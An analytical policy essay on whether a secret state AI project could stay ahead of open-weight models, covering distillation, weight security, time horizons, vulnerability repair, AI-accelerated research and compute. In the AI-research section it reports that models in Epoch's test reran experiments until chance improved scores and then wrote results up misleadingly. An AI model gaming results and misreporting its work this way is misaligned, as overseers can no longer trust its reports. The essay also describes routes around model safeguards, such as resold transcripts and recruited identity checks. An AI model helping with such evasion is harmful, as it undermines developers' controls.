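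If frontier models were withdrawn, Chinese developers might easily find other ways to teach their models to reason. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the American AI company Zyphra, points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts, but its developers prefer Claude because it is cheaper and less trouble. The essay also cites a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions. That version was less polished, but it learned to reason. However, reasoning text from closed models is now all over the web, so a model can pick some up in pre-training even when its developer collects none.

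Lambert took a similar view in February. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He didn't think distillation was crucial, and his *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) forecast that changes in access to it would not decide the balance between open and closed models. But Anthropic's September figures weaken the argument that DeepSeek collected too little to matter. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed, DeepSeek would have collected 120 to 300 billion tokens in two weeks in July.

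Moonshot's own advances are easier to document than what it gained from Claude. K3's new architecture is public, although the data recipes behind part of its 2.5-fold gain in efficiency could include Claude's answers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. A model that only imitated Opus would be unlikely to beat it on so many tests, even ones its maker had chosen.

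GLM-5.3, whose ExploitBench score more than doubled through post-training alone, is better evidence that public models depend on frontier models to improve. Anthropic alleges that before the release, Z.ai turned public lists of software flaws into hacking challenges, had another American company's top model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main grader. Z.ai had tried Fable first but gave up because of its safeguards. The three security agencies say that Z.ai collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 scored just below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, which is about what one would expect from a model trained well on GPT-5.5's outputs, though an independent developer six months behind might have reached the same score.

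Models' answers about their own origins are also unclear evidence. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a study by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that tricked models into revealing their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had made it. Such answers show that a model was trained on another model's text, but not how much that training improved it, and the text may have come from the web. Cheung concludes that distillation is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

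The gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch's general index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November, according to a chart by SCSP. Most of the catching up therefore happened before the campaigns that Anthropic counted. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate home-grown progress from distillation. Overall, the evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers months of work on each model, but that they could build good models without it.

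### What a secret project would shut off

A secret government project would not end distillation by itself. If American companies kept selling models at level C, open-weight developers could keep distilling them. Only the state's additional lead, S − C, would be out of their reach. To cut these developers off from frontier models, the government would also have to stop the companies from selling them.

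Restrictions work badly on a model that is still sold to the general public. Uren describes a grey market in which Chinese customers pay 70 to 90 per cent less than Anthropic's official prices, partly because resellers also sell the conversation logs. When the company demands identity checks, some agents travel to poor countries to recruit people to pass them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers bought transcripts the hardest part of distillation to stop, since the buyer never contacts the American company. Keeping a model from the general public seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use.

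The other channels would narrow but not close. Universities and open-weight developers would keep publishing, and researchers who left before the project began would still know what they had learned. The "four minute mile" effect would weaken because rivals can't try to match a breakthrough they haven't heard about, though one leaked result could be enough to get them to try.

Withdrawal could even make public models improve faster. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning has made data from people doing real work increasingly valuable, and that closed companies now have the advantage in this data because so many programmers use their tools. If those tools were withdrawn, many of these programmers would switch to tools from open-weight developers, who would gain their money and data.

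### Protecting weights from a hostile state

Once a rival can't buy access to the best model, stealing it becomes more attractive. A thief who publishes the weights raises F for everyone. A state would more likely keep them to itself, which raises its own capability R without raising the public floor.

A 2024 RAND study sets out five security levels for AI laboratories. The first is meant to keep out hobby hackers, and the fifth, SL5, has to withstand the most capable state espionage organisations. AI Frontiers describes these organisations as having more than 1,000 people, including hackers, spy recruiters and specialists in tampering with equipment before delivery. Such organisations can work on one target for years, and can learn about a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

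Protection at that level would take a purpose-built data centre with no outside network, armed guards, and checks on where every component came from. Staff with access to the weights would face long background investigations and constant monitoring. The NSA, for example, has required two authorised people to approve the most sensitive actions since Edward Snowden's leaks. Vetting could exclude many of the best candidates, since by some counts nearly half of top AI researchers come from China.

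Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, thinks these demands are narrower than they sound. Most staff never need to read the full weights, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. This helps protect the weights but does less to protect ideas. Delaney and Acharya report that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models.

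No laboratory is publicly known to have reached SL5. Google stated in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 was aligned with SL2, three levels lower, and outsiders can't tell where its competitors stand. Delaney and Acharya think SL5 would be too expensive for any single company and would slow its work. A government could pay, but it would also have to give up ordinary online access to the model. Nevo says nobody knows how to connect a model to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. An offline model would be safer from both theft and distillation, but only people inside the secure site could use it.

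### Two paths for the public floor

Suppose the US government withdrew all the leading American models tomorrow and continued the work in secret. Suppose also that the secret project started 8 points above the public floor on Epoch's index, which was the average gap in early 2026, and improved by 14 points a year.

In the first scenario, open-weight developers turn out to have relied heavily on reasoning copied from closed models, on using those models as judges and research assistants, and on seeing what the frontier could do. Without that help, their models' progress slows to only 7 points a year. The state's margin grows to 15 points after one year and 22 after two, so each further year of secrecy gives it a larger lead.

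In the second case, public models still improve by 14 points a year. Their developers pay experts, train on one another's models and do more reinforcement learning, and revenue from the new customers helps fund this work. The margin stays at 8 points, so secrecy protects about the same lead as before, however long the secrecy lasts.

The evidence so far suggests an outcome between the two, closer to the second. A one-off delay of eight months, near the lower end of the earlier estimate, would widen the margin to about 17 points, where it would stay. This might change if frontier models come to do most of the research, because open-weight developers would then lose their best means of doing research as well as the models they learn from.

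One way to find out is to compare how quickly open-weight developers match restricted models and models on general sale. If they match restricted models just as quickly, they don't need a model's outputs to match its abilities. The comparison is difficult because companies often release a similar model to the public soon after the restricted one. Fable 5, for instance, is a public version of Mythos 5.

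Another test is whether the lag grows when companies improve their defences. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it made it harder for new accounts to extract Claude's reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched that model 64 days later, which gives no sign that the lag grew. But one release is weak evidence, and Moonshot may have used older transcripts or other companies' models.

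A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, one on a closed model's answers and the other on human experts' solutions and its own successful attempts, then compare them on private tests. Anthropic has done related work and says that distillation brings "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has not said how large the gain was or how much of it a developer could have achieved by other means.

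## What can a lead of a few months achieve?

If a state's secret model stays a few months ahead of the best open-weight models, the state has those months to do things with AI that nobody else can yet do. The value of this lead depends on how fast AI is improving and how quickly the state can put a better model to use.

### From months to task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its testers time people on a large set of tasks and give the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

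If the horizon doubles every D months and public models are L months behind a secret one, the secret model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

ratio = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months (L) and that the closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months (D). L/D is therefore 0.8, which makes the closed models' horizon 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as the open models'. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, had a horizon of about 12 hours. According to Mozilla, both open and closed models can do tasks of less than eight hours and neither can do tasks of more than twelve, so the lead matters only for tasks in between.

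When AI improves faster, the same lag leaves public models further behind. If D were two months, a lag of 4.4 months would give a ratio of 4.6, so when a secret model could manage 12-hour tasks, a public one could manage tasks of only about 2.6 hours.

| Lag | D = 5.5 months | D = 4 months | D = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 2.8 | 8 |
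| 10 months | 3.5 | 5.7 | 32 |

On 3 December 2026, Raschka counted a lag of roughly three months for the best Chinese open-weight models and roughly six months for the best American ones. The earlier estimate of the lead for a state that takes over a company's unreleased model is ten months.

Estimates of D have fallen. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR's first set of tasks gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, cut their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A doubling time of two months is hypothetical, but a four-month doubling time would fall to two if AI research ran twice as fast.

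The formula also assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate. In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed ones. If both trends continued, the ratio would fall from 1.74 to 1 in about 11 months.

Time horizons are rough measurements. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that errors in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which is reassuring because the formula uses only D and L.

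However, equal ratios don't always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

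AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. This slower growth implies a larger D for real work, and so a smaller advantage from a lead of a few months.

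### Thresholds and relative strength

Some tasks, like designing the turbine blade in the earlier example, need a certain level of ability, and ability beyond that adds little. A state whose secret model reaches that level first is the only one that can do the task for L months, whatever the value of D. After that, the lead gives it no advantage on this task unless it has used the lead to get something lasting, such as a copy of a rival's files.

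In other contests, each side's result depends on how good the other side is. Two air forces might use AI to plan raids and to predict the enemy's, or one country's models might attack a network that another country's models defend. No fixed level is enough, and the better side keeps its advantage for as long as it stays ahead. Economists often model such contests with a formula like

P = Sᵐ / (Sᵐ + Rᵐ)

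where P is the state's chance of winning, S and R are the two sides' abilities, and m measures how far ability matters compared with luck. With a ratio of 1.74 and m = 1, the state wins about 64 per cent of the time. If m is 4, it wins 90 per cent. At a ratio of 4.6 the figures are 82 per cent and almost 100. Nobody knows the right m for a battle or a hacking campaign, and task length is only a stand-in for ability. But the example shows how a lead of a few months could be a slight edge in one contest and decisive in another.

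### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried out a short lead in public in April 2026, when it gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model this good at hacking. Anthropic planned for about 50 partners to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

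Britain's AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested that summer, got only about as far as a closed model from 2025, so closed models did have a lead, at least in this kind of test.

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

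Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and by 22 May had these results:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
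| Of those reported, repaired | 75 |

One flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker put up a fake bank website that looked genuine, but the maintainers fixed it.

The count of 75 is low partly because Anthropic took it early, when maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and partly because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also says that maintainers are overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws even if Mythos Preview found no more. To repair them all in six months, maintainers would have to fix about 650 a month.

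Companies repaired their own code much faster because they didn't have to find a volunteer, explain the problem and wait. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. For much of the world's software, then, a better model was no longer defenders' greatest need. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift support accordingly, from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and delivering the repairs.

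The lead lasted several months, depending on what counts as its end. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but blocked work useful for both attack and defence. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic extended the use of Mythos 5 in August. Business customers could have the model scan their code, but they received only its findings and suggested repairs. They couldn't give it their own instructions, which makes the model harder to use as a weapon.

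Downloadable weights took longer to arrive. Barry estimated that they lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best-prepared companies could use that time well, but it was short for the rest.

A repair also has to reach users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on Firefox repairs whose code was public but which users had not yet received as updates. The model turned these repairs into working attacks for six releases. Publishing a repair can therefore show attackers where to look, so the lead has to be long enough for defenders to find the flaw, repair it and deliver the update.

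That October brought a wave of announcements of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but thinks much of the activity behind the scenes is repair work. He expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time. Announcements are an ambiguous sign, since defenders announce flaws to get them fixed.

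A state with a secret model could run the same kind of programme without revealing the model. But it would have to report the flaws to maintainers, and thousands of expert reports from one source would attract attention. It would also have to give up using those flaws for spying, which it might otherwise do until someone else found them.

### Does a small lead in AI research grow?

Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead depends on AI that improves AI. The leader would use each model to help build the next while rivals worked with worse tools, so the lead would grow.

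Suppose a secret model is 8 points ahead of the best public model on Epoch's index and both improve by 14 points a year, which puts the public model about seven months behind. The secret model then becomes good enough to make its owner's research 1.7 times as fast, so it improves by 23.8 points a year. Outsiders get the same help about seven months later, when public models reach that level. By then the secret model is 13.6 points ahead. Its lead in points has grown by 70 per cent, but its lead in time is still about seven months.

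The margin stays at 13.6 points if the speed-up happens only once, but it keeps growing if each new model speeds research up further. The lag in months would grow too only if outsiders got less help than the leader did from models of the same ability, perhaps because they had fewer chips for experiments.

Evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes mainly from one company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what METR found when it spent time inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

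Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts in response to METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

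They based that date on several methods. Extending recent trends in research ability gave summer or early autumn 2027, while employees' reports of how much AI helps them suggested mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 once they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. However, even the most aggressive version of their earlier forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November 2026. They don't yet know why that forecast was wrong, which is a reason for caution about their new dates.

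Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the argument as a loop. A better model supplies more research labour, which makes the research effort more productive, which in turn yields a better model. The loop accelerates only if every link is strong enough. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The link from labour to research effort is more doubtful, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Progress has already doubled in speed without being held back by a lack of computing power, but that could still happen later. Davidson thinks either outcome is possible.

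The best evidence against early compounding comes from tests of whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better post-training method. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

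On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. Owen and Bye credited it with 15 per cent after correcting for its much slower training. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly. A laboratory that relied on them would have to check all their work, which would use up part of the time saved. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better, but didn't fully match the human method.

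AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two other case studies, in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' own authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors accepted neither result. METR saw similar weaknesses when it updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI as part of this work, and that METR's staff found none of them useful.

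These results are consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, because AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it. Suppose AI does a share p of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then moves 1/(1 − p) times as fast. AI needs to do only 41 per cent of the work to make research 1.7 times as fast, but 90 per cent to make it 10 times as fast. In these tests, models did badly at the parts that remain, such as choosing a promising question and recognising a bad result.

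A state should therefore expect its margin to widen as AI takes over the engineering, but to widen much further only if AI also learns to judge research. That could happen soon, since Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway loop. If D fell from four months to a third of that, a six-month lag would mean a ratio of about 23. The Aschenbrenner camp would then be right that a few months matter enormously, provided the state could keep its lead. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the weights.

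### Slow armies and fast models

Armed forces need time to put a new capability to use. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. An AI design model that is six months ahead at the start of such a programme will be obsolete long before the aircraft flies. Funding is also slow, because Congress approves most American defence spending a year at a time and Chinese programmes follow five-year plans.

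Software for intelligence analysis or planning is quicker to introduce, but officers still have to test it, connect it to their own systems and learn when to distrust it. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, not even the two that topped Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A general who needed reliable work from such a model would have to plan for people to check its output.

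Slow adoption doesn't necessarily cancel a lead, because the rival has to adopt the technology too. If the state takes A months to put a new model to use and its rival takes B months once a comparable model is public, the state has the capability to itself for

L + B − A months

If a state and its rival take equally long to put a new capability to use, the state keeps its full lead, but the lead begins later. Suppose, however, that the rival gets the capability six months after the state and needs 12 months to put it to use, while the state needs 18. Both then start using it at the same time, so the state has no advantage. If the rival needs only nine months, it starts using the capability three months before the state that invented it.

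Differences of that size between armies are quite plausible, and they can outweigh any lag that researchers have measured for public models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this argument in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon it has effects will depend largely on changes in people and organisations.

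Secrecy tends to make A longer because fewer people are allowed to use the model, they need clearances and secure rooms, and nobody outside can report its faults. Rivals who use public models can practise openly and learn from millions of other users. A state can recover some of this time by training its staff on the best public model, then switching to the secret one when the work requires it. Both models take instructions in ordinary language, so most of the training would carry over.

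Armies adopt new tools much faster in wartime, as Ukrainian and Russian units did with cheap drones. A few months' lead is therefore worth more to a state that is already fighting, or that already has the software, networks and trained staff it needs. It is worth very little to a state that would only then start buying equipment.

### How long a buffer does defence need?

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a new capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments can't permanently keep a dangerous level of capability from spreading, but can use the delay to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a similar aim of reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

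Toner's argument depends on the difference between training the best model and reaching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it, but matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper. If a certain level is enough to help a novice attack a power grid, more people will be able to reach it every year, and a government that tried to stop them all would need more and more intrusive controls. Nuclear controls have been at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out, but model weights have no such physical ingredient.

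The buffer's length also depends on the attacker. A rival state can run a very large open-weight model as soon as someone publishes it. A person with one good graphics card has to wait for a smaller model, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for one card matched the frontier within a year.

Defenders can begin only when they know what is coming. If public models lag by L months and defenders learn of the capability c months after the first model has it, the buffer is

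L − c months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities at once, which kept c close to zero. If a state had built the same model and hidden it for four months of a six-month lag, everyone else would have had two months left to repair flaws, less than the usual 90 days. Something similar happened when the companies privately warned the NSA about encryption, and most organisations that depend on encryption learned of the warning months later. Good forecasts can make c negative, and Toner recommends both work on forecasting and short delays before release.

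A state can help defenders by keeping a model's weights secret, but it hurts them by hiding what the model can do. An intelligence agency that wants to use a capability for attack has a reason to hide it, since a public warning would make its targets repair their systems.

The buffer can also disappear suddenly. Toner warns that a new technique might make models that are already public much better at hacking. GLM-5.3, whose gains in hacking came from post-training alone, is a partial example.

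Some people argue that defenders face no deadline if they always have a better model than the attackers. Toner thinks having a better model can help in some cases. A state could use its secret model to watch its own networks for attacks by weaker models, and would keep this benefit for as long as it stayed ahead. But a better model doesn't fix a hospital's old equipment if nobody there has the time or money to install the update.

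A few months are enough for defence when a small number of organisations control the repair and can deliver it quickly. Mozilla could repair Firefox in that time, and a cloud company can update its own servers. Volunteers with thousands of reports to read usually can't make repairs that fast, and neither can factories whose machines have to run without interruption. Biological defence is harder still. Toner's suggestions include new vaccines and larger stocks of protective equipment, and a state starting from nothing would need years for most of them. Rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA could come sooner.

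An attacker often needs much less than a few months. AISI's simulated network attack would take a human expert only about 20 hours, and a state with trained hackers and chosen targets could start using a better model on the first day. It would keep any documents it stole, even after the flaw it used has been fixed. But a power cut or a blocked supply system is useful only while it lasts, so a state that wanted to win a war this way would need forces ready to act at the same time.

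## What does computing power add that public weights do not?

Once somebody publishes a model as good as a state's secret one, the state is no longer months ahead. If it has more chips than its rivals, it may still get far more work out of the same weights, because every answer takes computing power and chips can't be downloaded as weights can. This advantage doesn't depend on secrecy, and it lasts as long as rivals can't buy, build or rent enough chips.

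### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

A model answers quickly only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to AI chips. Kimi K3 stores most of its 2.8 trillion parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up about

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A standard AI server has eight chips. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, hold only 1.13 terabytes.

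The actual file is even larger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. Part of the difference comes from the number format, in which every 32 weights share an 8-bit scaling factor. This adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, which for K3 can reach a million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the vLLM project, which makes a free program for running models.

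Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed to run a model. On the day Moonshot published the weights, the chipmaker AMD (2026) described a working set-up with eight of its MI355X chips. At 288 gigabytes each, they hold 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes for users' text after the weights are loaded. A buyer of H200s would need twelve chips for the weights alone, which in practice means two servers of eight.

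Moonshot's previous generation was much easier to run. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists eight H200s or eight H20s as enough to run that trillion-parameter model. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. When a better public model is also bigger, fewer people have the hardware to run it. People without it can round the weights to fewer bits, which makes the answers worse, or keep some of the weights in ordinary memory, which makes the answers slower.

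Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips. Spheron doesn't take this very seriously, and eight are enough to get an answer, but a larger group serves many users more efficiently. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so on a single server most of the memory holds experts that the current token doesn't need. With 64 chips, each chip stores fewer experts and can apply them to tokens from many users at once. An intelligence agency with a few dozen analysts could probably manage with a handful of servers, but thousands of agents working day and night would need a data centre.

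### Moonshot runs short of chips

Moonshot itself could not run K3 for everyone who wanted it. On 19 July 2026, a few days after announcing the model, it stopped accepting new subscribers. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded the company's projections and nearly reached the limits of its computing clusters. According to TechNode (2026), Moonshot gave all its available computing power to existing customers and planned to let new ones in gradually as it added more. Eight days after it stopped accepting subscribers, Moonshot published the weights, and other companies could run the model too.

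"We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in the year, adding that this had pushed the company towards basic research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Efficiency has not solved its shortage of computing power, though. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that the company was soon discussing a much larger successor, Kimi K4, and would need more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to train it.

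A company can train one of the world's best models and still fail to serve its customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers the explanation that export controls have more effect on a country's whole AI industry than on any single training run. A developer can gather its chips for one run and finish it in a few months, but the computing power needed to use the finished model grows with the number of users and the amount of work they want done. Rankings of the best models are therefore a poor measure of how much AI a country can use.

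### Buying results with repeated attempts

A state with spare chips can let a model reason for longer, have many agents work on different parts of a job, or have the model attempt the same job repeatedly. The computing power needed rises quickly as tasks get longer. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a talk based on data from Artificial Analysis, the speaker says a typical agent's task takes 20 to 100 turns, each of which uses more tokens.

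Splitting a job among agents works well if the parts are independent, as when a thousand agents each search a different program for flaws. It helps much less when each step depends on the one before. A chain of 200 one-minute steps takes more than three hours, however many chips the state owns.

The value of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has a chance p of succeeding each time, the attempts are independent, and somebody can reliably recognise a success. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

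1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, a model given 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The table shows the number of attempts needed to reach a given chance of success.

| Chance per attempt | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

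Rivals that can afford enough chips can make up for part of a gap in capability. Suppose a state's secret model succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the best public model 1 per cent. The public model needs about five times as many attempts for the same result. If each attempt uses the same amount of computing power, a rival with five times as many chips as the state can match the secret model in the same time. A rival with the same number of chips needs five times as long, and one with a fifth as many needs 25 times as long.

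The computing power an attempt uses matters as much as its chance of success. If the secret model is so large that each attempt takes five times as much computing power as the public model needs, its advantage on this job disappears.

Repeated attempts have improved results in practice. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a set of real software faults to repair. It repaired 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it repaired 56 per cent, counting a fault as repaired if any attempt passed the tests. The best single-attempt result at the time, from a system built on stronger closed models, was 43 per cent.

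### Where more attempts don't help

The same experiment shows the formula's main weakness, which is that an average score hides how much the model's chance of success varies between faults. If the chance had been 15.9 per cent for every fault, 250 attempts at each would have repaired practically all of them. Yet 44 per cent stayed broken, so the model's chance on those must have been tiny or zero. After 10,000 failed attempts, a state can't easily tell whether the model needs another 10,000 or will never succeed, in which case the state may need a better model.

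Attempts by one model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so they are less independent than the formula assumes. A state could vary the instructions or use several public models to give the extra attempts a better chance of finding something new.

The other requirement is a reliable check. Suppose the check accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

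p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If f is 1 per cent, meaning the check accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers, then 84 per cent of the accepted answers are right for a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time. That share falls to 50 per cent for a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and to 9 per cent for one that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. Extra attempts don't improve these shares, because they add right answers and convincing wrong ones in the same proportion. A slightly faulty check therefore does the most damage to the side with the weaker model. The lucky scores in Epoch's test of AI research are an example.

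Some of a state's work is easy to check reliably. An attack program can be tested on a copy of the target system, and a computer can check every line of a formal mathematical proof. But no test can quickly show whether an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions is right, and engineers have to make and test a new alloy before they know how good it is. On tasks without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that when they picked the most common answer, making more than a few hundred attempts stopped improving the results.

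Failed attempts can also expose hackers. Those who practise on a copy of a network can fail 99 times unnoticed, but if they have to practise on the real one, the defenders may well notice the first few failures. A model that succeeds at once is then much more useful than one that needs 100 attempts.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. It estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running.

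American companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at over 70 per cent, with Google alone at about 25 per cent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. Customs records show where chips go rather than who owns them, so they give a somewhat different picture. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Taiwanese news site yam News, citing the same research, reports that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

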